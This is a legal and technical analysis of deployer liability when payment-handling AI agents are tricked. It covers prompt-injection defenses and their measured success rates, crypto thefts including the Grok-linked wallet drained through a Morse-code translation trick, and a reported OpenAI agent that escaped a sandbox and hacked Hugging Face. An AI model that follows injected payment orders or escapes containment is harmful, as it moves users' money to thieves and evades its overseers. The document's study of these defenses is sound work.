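Attacks that unfold over many steps, with the attacker's text spread across several records, still succeeded 29.4% of the time against ToolFence, down from 76.3% with no defense. The design also failed when the user's own request named the thief's account, which in one case was described as a new landlord's. The same failure would occur if an employee of the travel company copied an account number from a false email into the request, so the phone call is still necessary.

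An attacker can also falsify the facts an agent works from, such as who sent a message, without giving it any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent running GPT-5.2, although ordinary injected instructions almost never did. Dividing the work between two models, without tracking the data, lowered the rate to 25.0%. CaMeL's strictest data tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% when undefended.

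*APPA* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to strict tracking, which treats everything that follows from an untrusted document as untrusted. Once the agent has read such a document, it may be unable to finish its task. An example policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is simpler but no less burdensome. It forbids any irreversible action that originates in retrieved text and sends every other payment to a person for review, which creates a queue.

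### Checks at the moment of signing

A crypto transaction can do more than pay someone. It can swap tokens, let another party take tokens later or give away control of a program that holds money. Many wallets therefore simulate a transaction and show its effects before the owner signs. But conditions can change between the simulation and the execution. The owner of a token might raise its transfer fee from zero to 90% in the meantime. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this state drift and proposes a guard against it, which works in four steps:

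1. The agent proposes a transaction to the guard, a separate program that holds the signing key.
2. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain. It refuses if, for example, money would go to an unlisted personal address or an untrusted party would keep permission to take tokens.
3. A solver, a program that either proves a statement for every case or finds a counterexample, checks that the loss stays within a limit at any price within 0.5% of the current one.
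4. The guard signs the transaction together with conditions, such as the least that must arrive in the wallet. If any condition fails during execution, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

The limit on each transaction in Ghosh's tests was

L ≤ 0.03V + $25

Here V is the value that leaves the wallet, excluding payments to approved payees, and L is the part of that value that does not come back in another form. A $10,000 trade could therefore lose at most $325. The guard also refused any transaction that would bring a session's total losses above $5,000.

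Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were thefts and 120 were harmless:

| Safeguard | Thefts prevented | Harmless transactions completed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver, without conditions at execution | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $855,000 |
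| Full guard | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $42,000 |

In 50 of the thefts, the attacker changed the conditions after the check. Simulation missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40, but attackers gained nothing from these thefts under the full guard. The full guard's nine failures all involved an exchange that paid slightly less than a fair price on each of 20 to 30 trades. Every trade was within the limit, so only the session budget stopped the losses, which reached up to $4,760. The allowlist blocked this exchange because it was not on it.

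Ghosh also asked a language model to review transactions. Showing it the simulation made it worse at spotting one attack, in which the thief replaced an exchange's program after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions without the simulation and all five with it.

The scripted tests assumed that the thief had already deceived the agent. To see how often that would happen, Ghosh ran 20 episodes in which a model operated the wallet, with Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each doing the same ten tasks. Six of the tasks contained an injection, making 12 attacks in all:

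- **Refused by the models:** Both ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, and neither paid a false fee, though Haiku abandoned that task altogether. Opus also declined a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership of a treasury.
- **Blocked by a safety filter:** Haiku reported that it had tried to follow the giveaway and ownership instructions. A filter in the software that ran the agent stopped both before they reached the guard.
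- **Refused by the guard and the allowlist:** Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claimed to move tokens to another blockchain. Either safeguard alone would have stopped it.

Four of the 12 attacks deceived a model, but with so few attacks the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Ghosh ran everything on a local test network with simplified programs and told the models so, which may have made them more careful. He also designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 131 prevented thefts do not predict how the guard would perform against real criminals. The bridge result is still instructive, because a deposit into a fake bridge looks the same as one into a real bridge, so the guard would refuse the real one too unless someone had approved it in advance.

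The guard adds little delay or expense. It added about 0.2 seconds and between $0.10 and $3 per transaction at the network prices Ghosh considered. The bigger drawback is that it can block harmless transactions, because ordinary trading fees also count towards the session budget. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, the budget blocked nine. The guard can also have flaws of its own. An audit of the first version found one that let a token's owner take part of a payment unnoticed.

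### Three hard cases

Suppose a deployer offers a shopping agent with a prepaid card holding $200. Even with a 10% chance each year of losing it all, the expected annual loss is $20, about what half an hour of an employee's time costs. Calling every new merchant would not be worth the cost. The deployer should still use any free limits the card issuer provides and turn off automatic refills, which would allow losses above $200.

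The answer changes if the deployer runs this agent for 10,000 customers. Together they hold $2 million, and the same hidden text on a popular shopping site could reach many of them in a day. One payment check serves every customer, so a $15,000 system would cost $1.50 per customer. A court that looked only at one customer's $200 would underestimate what reasonable care required.

Several safeguards older than language models could be called basic for the travel company with $1 million. It has regular suppliers, so an allowlist with phone calls to confirm new accounts costs about $2,400 a year. A daily cap and a small working balance limit losses even from attacks nobody has thought of. An approval threshold of $5,000 would rarely interrupt an agent whose average payment is $100.

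A separation design is harder to require of the travel company. Suppose the design lost functions at the rate in Li and colleagues' test, so that employees had to handle 2% of the agent's 5,000 monthly payments at ten minutes each. That would cost about $8,000 a year, which would be worth paying if the company had no other protection, but not if a cap had already reduced the expected loss to $400. At CaMeL's rate of lost function, the employees' work would cost about $93,000 a year, more than the expected loss without any safeguards.

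A trading agent that deals with unknown counterparties cannot use an allowlist for every trade, and it cannot wait a day before each one. But the deployer can let it trade with strangers through approved exchanges while allowing withdrawals only to the customer's own account, with a delay before any change to that account. This would stop a thief from simply ordering a transfer. A limit on total trading losses is also a basic safeguard, because a thief can still take money through bad trades.

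Whether the deployer also needs a signing guard depends on the wallet's balance and on how the technique develops. A few dollars per transaction is a small cost for a wallet with $1 million, but a court could hesitate to require a tool that Ghosh had tested only on his own network. His guard also refuses tokens without a reliable price, including the newly issued tokens that some trading agents are built to buy. A deployer that makes an exception for these tokens loses the guard's protection where fraud is easiest, and must then rely on a small balance and a daily limit on purchases.

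## Security failures behind actual thefts

The companies hit by the best-documented crypto thefts lacked protections much simpler than a signing guard. One had no emergency stop switch, and another lost a working safeguard when it rewrote its software. Only one of these thefts, from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok, involved AI agents. The others are still useful because they also involved irreversible transfers, and because regulators or the companies themselves investigated what went wrong.

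### The Nomad Bridge

Illusory Systems, the developer of the Nomad Bridge, defeated two victims' negligence claims in *Singh* without a ruling on whether its security was reasonable. In December 2025 the FTC took up that question when it announced its own case over the same theft. The FTC enforces a statute, so neither the economic loss rule nor the company's terms of service barred its case.

A bridge locks a customer's tokens on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another, so it holds the deposits of everyone who has not yet moved their tokens back. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Illusory updated the bridge's code on 21 June 2022 in response to a security audit. The new code interacted badly with a value already stored in the program, so the bridge would carry out any withdrawal message it had not processed before, genuine or not.

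Nobody exploited the error for almost six weeks. On 1 August one thief used it, others copied the method, and hundreds of nearly identical transactions emptied the bridge of about $186 million within hours. "White hat" hackers took some of the tokens to keep them from the thieves and later returned them. Illusory recovered about $37.5 million. The FTC puts users' losses at more than $100 million. Subtracting the recovered sum from the total leaves about $148.5 million, and the FTC does not explain the difference.

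Several of the FTC's allegations concern testing. Illusory had mostly tested whether the bridge accepted valid messages and had not tested whether it would reject certain invalid ones, the kind a thief would send. Months before the theft, an engineer told the chief executive that a serious earlier flaw had reached the live system for lack of testing. A potential business partner warned that upgrades were inherently risky and could make funds unrecoverable. Senior executives also knew that an engineer had asked how much work proper testing would take.

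Other allegations concern the company's response. Illusory had no automated system to detect unusual transactions. It heard of the theft from a social media user, and its lead engineers at first suspected that the user's screenshots were fake. It had no written security plan and no switch to stop the bridge. An engineer on a plane had to message pieces of code to the manager on duty, and they shut the bridge down only after it was empty. Yet the company had mocked, on one of its marketing pages, the "absurdity" of letting $100 million leave in one transaction without a "circuit breaker", an automatic or manual stop. A senior engineer had also proposed circuit breakers to the chief operating officer.

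The FTC alleges that "readily available and relatively low-cost measures" could have prevented or reduced the loss, but it doesn't say what they would have cost. The Hand test needs care here because an alarm that detects a theft and a switch that stops the bridge are of little use without each other. Suppose that each costs $100,000 a year, that the chance of losing the $186 million is 1% a year, and that the two together would prevent half the loss. The pair would save an expected $930,000 a year for $200,000, while either one alone might save almost nothing. A court that tested each precaution separately could wrongly excuse the company for having neither.

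### Poor security and false promises

The FTC brought two counts against Illusory. In Count 1, it alleges that the company's poor security was an unfair practice, under the same three-part test as in *Wyndham*. This count covers the failures in testing, staffing, detection and emergency response, as well as the warnings that the company ignored.

Count 2 alleges deception. Illusory had advertised a "security-first" service, and its account on X had quoted its chief executive as saying, "We're secure... period". The FTC argues that such statements implied secure software development, which the company did not practice. To win on this count, the FTC would have to show that the claims were misleading and mattered to customers, but not that better security was worth its cost.

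Some of the internal messages the FTC cites support the second count more than the first. When a bug in the bridge's website cost a user money, an employee suggested reimbursing the user, but executives refused because it would encourage more claims. The chief operating officer agreed with the refusal because "there are no guarantees of safety". This contrasts sharply with the advertising, though it does not prove that the code was badly tested. Another engineer found that 36 wallets for the "Watchers", the bridge's fraud monitors, were running low on funds and needed manual attention. Iagon's surviving fraud claim in *Singh* also concerned the Watchers.

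A deployer that makes no promises about its agent's security would avoid a charge like Count 2, but not one like Count 1. If it calls the agent "secure" while giving it unlimited payment authority, it risks both charges.

### What the settlement proves

Illusory settled before any judge heard the evidence. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company neither admits nor denies the allegations, apart from the facts that give the FTC jurisdiction, and waives its right to findings of fact. The FTC said in its announcement that it issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof. The case therefore does not establish that Illusory was negligent, or even that every event in the complaint happened as the FTC described.

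Federal rules of evidence generally bar a victim from showing a jury the settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. The victim's lawyers could still use the complaint to identify which engineers' messages to demand from the company.

The case is also a warning to other companies. In *Wyndham*, Judge Ambro counted an earlier FTC complaint among the reasons the hotel company had fair notice. Since December 2025, companies deploying agents that can make irreversible transfers have been able to read that the FTC expects them to have a way to stop such transfers.

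The proposed order spells out that expectation. Illusory must have a way to quickly pause or limit any system that allows irrevocable actions, such as unrecoverable transfers, when the system behaves unexpectedly. If this is technically infeasible, an executive must explain why under oath. The order also requires Illusory to base each safeguard on the volume of assets at risk and the likelihood of a loss, which are close to Hand's L and P. These terms are more specific than the bare instruction to be reasonable that made the FTC's order in *LabMD* unenforceable, though what counts as a "comprehensive" security program is still open to argument.

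An independent assessor would examine the program every two years, and the chief executive would certify compliance every year. The order would last ten years, half the term that FTC policy has long set for such orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders*. Once the order is final, each violation could cost Illusory up to $51,744. Illusory would have to return whatever remained of the recovered $37.5 million but not compensate users for the rest of their losses from its own funds.

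The order appears to still be a proposal. The FTC's two commissioners voted to accept it for public comment, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) opened a 30-day comment period that December. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the agency then had to decide whether to withdraw from the agreement or make the order final. It finalized a similar settlement with Illuminate Education, announced alongside Nomad's, in June 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final nod to settlement with Illuminate over student data* (2026). That month, the FTC's online case list still had the original summary of the Nomad case and didn't mention a final order, though this is weak evidence because the list may have been out of date. Illusory agreed to comply from the day it signed, but penalties apply only to violations after the order becomes final.

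### The Grok-linked wallet

On 4 May 2026 a thief took 3 billion DRB, a crypto token, from a wallet linked to Grok's account on X. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers questions in public posts. Bankr, the chat-based trading service, takes orders from public posts that tag its account, @bankrbot. It had automatically created the wallet for Grok, as it does for every X account that interacts with it, and nobody at xAI administered the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

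The thief first needed the wallet to have wider transfer powers, which Bankr gave to holders of a membership token. BeInCrypto reports that the thief sent this token to Grok's wallet as a gift, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives the same account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports only that the thief had found such a token in the wallet beforehand. In both versions, the permission came from Bankr's rules, not from a decision by xAI. If the token was a gift, a stranger could expand the wallet's powers without anyone's approval.

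The thief then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok published the translation, which tagged @bankrbot and ordered it to send the tokens to the thief's address. Bankr's agent treated this reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. The thief moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X account that had posted the message. CryptoSlate could not examine the deleted post, which may also have contained formatting tricks.

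The theft was possible because Bankr treated Grok's public replies as payment orders, and anyone on X could influence those replies. Grok translated a message on request, as chatbots normally do, and Bankr carried out the resulting order because it was built to accept orders from Grok's account. The thief did not have to steal a private key or find a flaw in a blockchain program.

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives both roughly $150,000 and a value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000, but its summary is AI-generated and hardly counts as independent confirmation. Token prices change quickly, and selling 3 billion tokens can itself lower the price, so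 the thief may have received less than the last quoted price implied.

Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had been returned. The remaining 20%, worth $30,000 to $40,000 on these estimates, was still under discussion. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, instead called it theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

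The best evidence of carelessness comes from Bankr itself. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr therefore cannot easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because it had already built a defense against it. Keeping the block would also have cost very little. If copying and testing it would have taken $500 of a developer's time, it was worth including as long as the yearly chance of losing $150,000 was above one in 300.

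The lost block was a narrow safeguard, since it would not have stopped an injection through another chatbot's account. Limits on recipients and amounts would have protected the wallet more broadly. CryptoSlate found that Bankr's documentation describes recipient allowlists and a read-only mode, and reports that account owners could already turn off orders sent through replies on X. BeInCrypto reports that Bankr added this option after the theft. The difference could matter in a lawsuit, because companies often defend themselves by pointing to a safety setting the customer ignored. That defense would be weak here even if CryptoSlate is right, because Bankr had created the wallet automatically and nobody at xAI was managing its settings.

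xAI has a better defense. Grok's job was to answer strangers, and a chatbot's developer can't check every sentence against the commands that other companies' software might obey. CryptoSlate suggests screening Grok's replies for text that looks like a command, which might be reasonable for a known payment service such as Bankr. But Bankr could solve the problem more directly by not treating the replies as orders.

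### An old permission and a forged screen

The March 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge shows how a small lapse in managing keys can undermine an apparently strict control. Sky Mavis, the developer of the game *Axie Infinity*, built the bridge to require signatures from five of nine approved computers, called validators, for each withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's community, ran another. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO allowed it to sign on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but the permission remained in place.

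According to the review Sky Mavis published after the theft, attackers deceived an employee with targeted messages and got into the company's systems. They gained control of its four validators and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, worth about $540 million that day. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, and acknowledged that it had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It later restored users' tokens, partly with money from a $150 million funding round.

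Canceling the permission in December would have taken almost no effort and forced the attackers to find another key. Deployers can easily make the same mistake by giving an agent wider access for a busy week or a trial and failing to revoke it afterward. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, an organization makes much the same mistake by reviewing its procurement agent's permissions only once.

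Human approval failed to prevent a theft at the exchange Bybit. In February 2025 attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, took about $1.5 billion in ether from a wallet that required several people's signatures. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction the staff signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit covered the loss, so its customers kept their balances.

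Bybit had reason to check each transaction on a second, independent screen, even though the break-in happened at a supplier. It held more than $1 billion in one wallet, and four months earlier thieves had used a similar deception to take about $50 million from the lending project Radiant Capital. A deployer that lets its agent write the summary on an approval screen takes the same kind of risk.

The four thefts compare as follows:

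| Theft | Weakness | Earlier warning | Missing safeguard | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad, 2022 (as the FTC alleges) | Faulty update let anyone withdraw | Engineers and a potential partner had raised concerns | Tests with invalid messages, an alarm and a stop switch | Mostly users; about $37.5 million recovered |
| Ronin, 2022 | One company could produce five of nine signatures | The need for the extra permission had ended | Removal of old permissions, monitoring of withdrawals | Users at first, then Sky Mavis and its investors |
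| Bybit, 2025 | Approvers relied on a screen the attackers had altered | The similar theft from Radiant Capital | Independent check of what staff were signing | Bybit |
| Grok and Bankr, 2026 | Bankr obeyed Grok's public replies | Bankr had once blocked those replies | The old block, limits on recipients and amounts | The Grok-linked wallet; 80% reportedly returned |

Nomad and Bankr both lost money after changing their software. As a precaution, a company replacing an agent or its model can first list the safeguards in the old version and test that each still works in the new one.

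Reports of many other thefts give too little information to judge whether anyone took enough care. In *Duelbits crypto casino goes offline after $7 million theft*, White reports an apparent break-in in September 2026 to a hot wallet, one whose keys are on an internet-connected computer. In *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, she describes thefts from sixteen wallets at three AI-related projects, including almost $290,000 from a contract used for payroll. One victim was Fetch.ai, whose toolkit Louck had examined for flaws, but the number of wallets suggests that the attacker gained broad access to the companies' systems rather than deceiving an agent.

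The trading service Bullpen suffered a theft on 24 November 2026. According to CoinLab's *Bullpen hack explained*, the thief reached 18 or 19 accounts from an early test version and sold $2.57 million in tokens from the wallet of a trader known as Ansem. The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the weak point was something left over from the test version. The price of the ANSEM token fell by nearly half, so people whose wallets the thief never touched also lost money. A company would be least likely to owe a duty of care to strangers like these.

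### Hindsight and the agents that nobody robbed

A jury hears about a company's precautions only after they have failed. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on judgments of negligence in an experiment published in 1995. Participants decided whether a city should pay for an operator who could prevent a flood at a bridge, an expense that was justified if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who didn't know the outcome, 24% wanted the city to pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying. Warning participants about hindsight made little difference.

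The travel company would face the same problem. Its $15,000 cap is justified if the yearly chance of losing the whole balance is above about 1.5%, and after a theft almost any juror would guess a higher figure. The theft is some evidence that the risk was high, but one theft is not enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk with any confidence.

Hindsight also affects which warnings people notice. The FTC picked the engineers' complaints about testing out of Illusory's records when it already knew that testing had failed. Engineers at many companies ask for more time and tests, and most of their worries never lead to a theft. A fair judge would ask how specific each warning was and how many others the company had received. By that standard, the engineer who reported that a serious flaw had already reached the live system gave a better warning than the business partner who remarked that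 upgrades are risky.

A company's actions before the theft are less open to this distortion. Bankr's old block shows what its developers thought was worth preventing before anyone had lost money. American evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness. The stronger block that Bankr added after the theft would therefore not count as proof of negligence, although a claimant could mention it if Bankr disputed that such a block was feasible.

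The lack of information about agents that nobody robbed is harder to overcome. The OECD and the AI Incident Database collect incidents rather than sampling all deployers, so their records can't be used to estimate how often a typical agent loses money or how much a safeguard helps. Suppose thieves rob ten of 1,000 deployers in a year, and nine of those ten had no payment cap. Comparing theft rates with and without a cap also requires knowing how many of the 1,000 had one. If 900 had no cap, the theft rate is 1% both with and without a cap. If only 500 had no cap, the rate is 1.8% without a cap and 0.2% with one.

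Even those rates would leave out part of a cap's benefit, because a cap mainly reduces the size of a theft. A company that loses $200 to a hidden instruction may never report it, while a loss of $150,000 makes the news. Crypto thefts are also easier for outsiders to see, because the transfers appear on a public ledger, while a diverted hotel payment appears only in private bank records. Published cases therefore probably overstate the average loss and the share of thefts that involve crypto, and understate the total number of thefts.

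For these reasons, a claimant can't calculate P, the probability of loss in the Hand test, from a list of incidents. The deployer's own logs would be better evidence. If the travel company's payment tool refused 30 transfers to unlisted accounts last year, and the logs show that 12 of them resulted from hidden instructions, the company knew that thieves were trying and roughly how often they deceived the model. An insurer that covered many deployers could also compare losses with and without each safeguard, because its records would include the customers who never made a claim.

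## Proving that the failure caused the loss

A customer who can show that the deployer was careless must still prove that the carelessness caused the loss. A court decides whether the loss would have happened anyway (factual causation), and then whether it is closely enough connected to the fault for the company to be liable (legal causation). Even a long list of missing safeguards does not settle either issue. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports that a California federal judge permanently dismissed a proposed class action against the exchange OKCoin, ruling that its alleged lack of certain safeguards did not show it was liable for the losses.

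### What the missing safeguard would have stopped

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the travel company's agent send the whole $1 million to a thief in one transfer. Suppose also that the company had carelessly omitted the $5,000 daily cap, which would have limited the loss to $10,000 if employees noticed within two days. The missing cap therefore caused $990,000 of the loss. A customer who lost a $2,000 trip could claim $1,980, because the customer would have lost the other $20 even if the company had been careful.

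Both sides could dispute the $10,000. The customers might argue that the payment tool would have refused the single transfer and the thief would have got nothing. The company might reply that the thief would have tried again with smaller sums, and that its employees would have needed ten days to notice, which would raise the unavoidable loss to $50,000. The customers have to prove that their version is more likely than not to be true.

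If the thief had instead diverted small invoices that never reached the daily cap, the company would have been just as careless to omit the cap, but the omission would have caused none of the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks more broadly whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, customers bear any loss that would have occurred even if the company had been careful.

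A safeguard that works only sometimes is harder to assess. Suppose attacks succeed at a rate *p* without a filter and *q* with it. If every attack that beats the filter would also have succeeded without it, the chance that the filter would have stopped a given successful attack is

1 − *q*/*p*

ToolFence, a system that checks where a payee's details come from, cut the success rate of multi-step attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%, so it would have stopped about 61% of the successful ones. Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 cut attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of only about 27%. Under the usual standard of proof, a customer must show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the loss. A customer who lost $10,000 could therefore recover all of it if the missing safeguard was ToolFence, but nothing if it was Anthropic's.

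Some states soften this result in medical malpractice cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. A court that extended this approach to agents would award $6,100 in the first case and $2,700 in the second, but courts have rarely extended it outside medicine. Without such a rule, a deployer could omit several weak filters and argue that none of them alone would probably have prevented the loss. Three independent filters that each stopped 27% of successful attacks would together stop about 61%, so a court should consider them together if reasonable care required all three.

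The Nomad Bridge allegedly lacked an alarm and a stop switch, but neither would have prevented much alone. Bankr would have less room to argue that its failure didn't cause the loss, because the block it dropped would have stopped the theft from the Grok-linked wallet by itself.

### When a thief comes between

The company may accept that a cap would have prevented the loss but argue that the thief, not the company, caused it. A third party's deliberate crime can break the chain of legal causation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, however, it does not if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Without this rule, a company that had a duty to guard against theft could escape liability by blaming the thief.

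In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewelry. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was exactly what locking the door would have guarded against. A cap on payments to new payees has much the same purpose, so the thief's email would not excuse the travel company.

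Causation is harder to prove when the harm differs from the danger that the precaution addressed. If the thief also copied customers' home addresses from the agent's inbox and burgled their houses, the missing cap would not have contributed to the burglaries. A customer who lost a business deal because her trip was canceled would also have trouble recovering the lost profit from the company.

Fraud claims involve a different kind of causation, because the claimant must prove that a false statement induced the payment. In *SKAT v Solo Capital*, the Danish tax authority sued in England over wrongful refunds that its system had paid automatically once someone submitted a completed form. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* explains that the court distinguished exploiting the system from deceiving the authority. A deployer suing a thief's accomplices for fraud in England could face the same obstacle,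 although an agent that interprets an email differs from a program that only checks a form. The customers' negligence claim does not require anyone to have been deceived.

### The defense that the agent acted on its own

A company that cannot blame the thief may try to blame the agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the "responsibility gap" behind this defense. The software has no legal personality, and neither its developer nor its user can predict what it will do, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. The paper is about criminal law, where guilt often depends on intention. The argument is weaker in negligence, because giving unpredictable software access to $1 million can itself be careless.

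Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of this defense succeeding. It cited Air Canada's failed attempt to call its chatbot a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

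Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. In California, the travel company could not argue that the model, not the company, decided to pay the thief. It could still argue that nobody could have expected this kind of injection, or that a reasonable filter would have missed it. Defense lawyers can make much of the old argument in these terms, so the law changes less than its wording suggests. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

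As of early December 2026, American courts do not appear to have decided whether a deployer is liable in negligence for money that its agent lost. The nearest appellate ruling concerns access to a website. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI agent from using Amazon on customers' behalf. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user who gives the agent a task, not Perplexity, has "accessed" Amazon's computers. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for agents.

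Companies that offer agents to consumers might cite the ruling to argue that the customer made the payment. But the court was interpreting anti-hacking statutes, and a company can cause a loss through poor safeguards without making the payment itself. The argument would not help the travel company, because it is the user of its own agent. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* notes that the judges also left open whether a more autonomous system could change the outcome.

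Foreign courts disagreed in 2026 about whether companies are responsible for what their AI systems write. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers. According to Li (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court in China refused to hold a developer liable after its chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Neither case involved an agent authorized to make payments.

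A pending American case could have more influence. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, claiming a public nuisance. In the complaint, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

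If a court accepts Bonta's argument, later claimants could cite the ruling to argue that an agent's surprising method does not excuse the company that gave it the opportunity. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

### Stolen money and stolen data

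Claimants in federal court also need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and the court can remedy. Data breach victims often struggle to show such an injury before a criminal uses their information. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could sue for damages because the company had sent misleading reports about them to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because a risk of future harm was not enough. Federal appeals courts still disagree about when an exposed Social Security number counts as a present injury.

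Even data breach victims who suffer fraud must connect it to a particular breach, and the same card number may have leaked from several companies. The loss and its cause are easier to prove when the money itself is stolen, because the loss is immediate and payment records or a public blockchain usually show which transfer caused it.

The customer must still have borne the loss. If the travel company covers the stolen money and delivers every trip, its customers have little to claim. A refund from a card issuer or the return of stolen tokens may also leave only a small loss. The amount can be uncertain when token prices change. If a thief takes 1,000 tokens worth $10 each and they trade at $25 by the trial, the loss could be $10,000 or $25,000, depending on the date the court uses to value the tokens.

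### Customers and model providers who share the blame

Under comparative fault, a court reduces a claimant's compensation by the claimant's share of the blame. Suppose a customer gives a trading service's agent access to $50,000, although the strategy needs only $5,000, and a thief steals it all because the service had no withdrawal controls. If a jury puts 30% of the blame on the customer, the customer recovers $35,000. At 60%, the customer would recover $20,000 in California but nothing in most states, which deny compensation to claimants who bear more than about half the blame. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally deny it to a claimant who was careless at all.

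A careful court would also consider which part of the loss the excessive access caused. The customer needed to expose the first $5,000, so the 30% reduction should apply only to the other $45,000. The customer would then recover $36,500.

Vague instructions should count against a customer only if they helped to cause the loss. Telling an agent to pay any bill that arrives by email helps a thief in a way that asking it to find a hotel in Rome does not. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

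Yao compares the man to a client who hires an independent contractor and chooses the goal but not the means. On this view, a general request for meetings does not authorize a five-figure commitment, and the companies that supplied or ran the agent may be liable for omitting spending caps or a confirmation step. The user's share of the liability grows if he knowingly gave the agent blanket payment authority. The analogy is imperfect because an agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued. Yao does not settle how the companies would divide their share.

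In Yao's scheme, switching off approvals would also count against a customer, but only to the extent that the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A customer who clicked through a general warning has accepted less of the risk than one who chose a $5,000 limit after reading what could go wrong. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out a related difficulty in British payment law, where concepts such as reasonable care and gross negligence are hard to apply when the agent, not the customer, was deceived.

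The deployer may also blame the model provider. If the travel company had used one of the models that Louck found easiest to deceive, it could argue that a model harder to deceive would have prevented the theft. The provider would answer that the company chose the model, could have tested it cheaply, and gave it control of $1 million. That answer is strong if the provider published the model's failure rates, and much weaker if it advertised the model as safe for payments.

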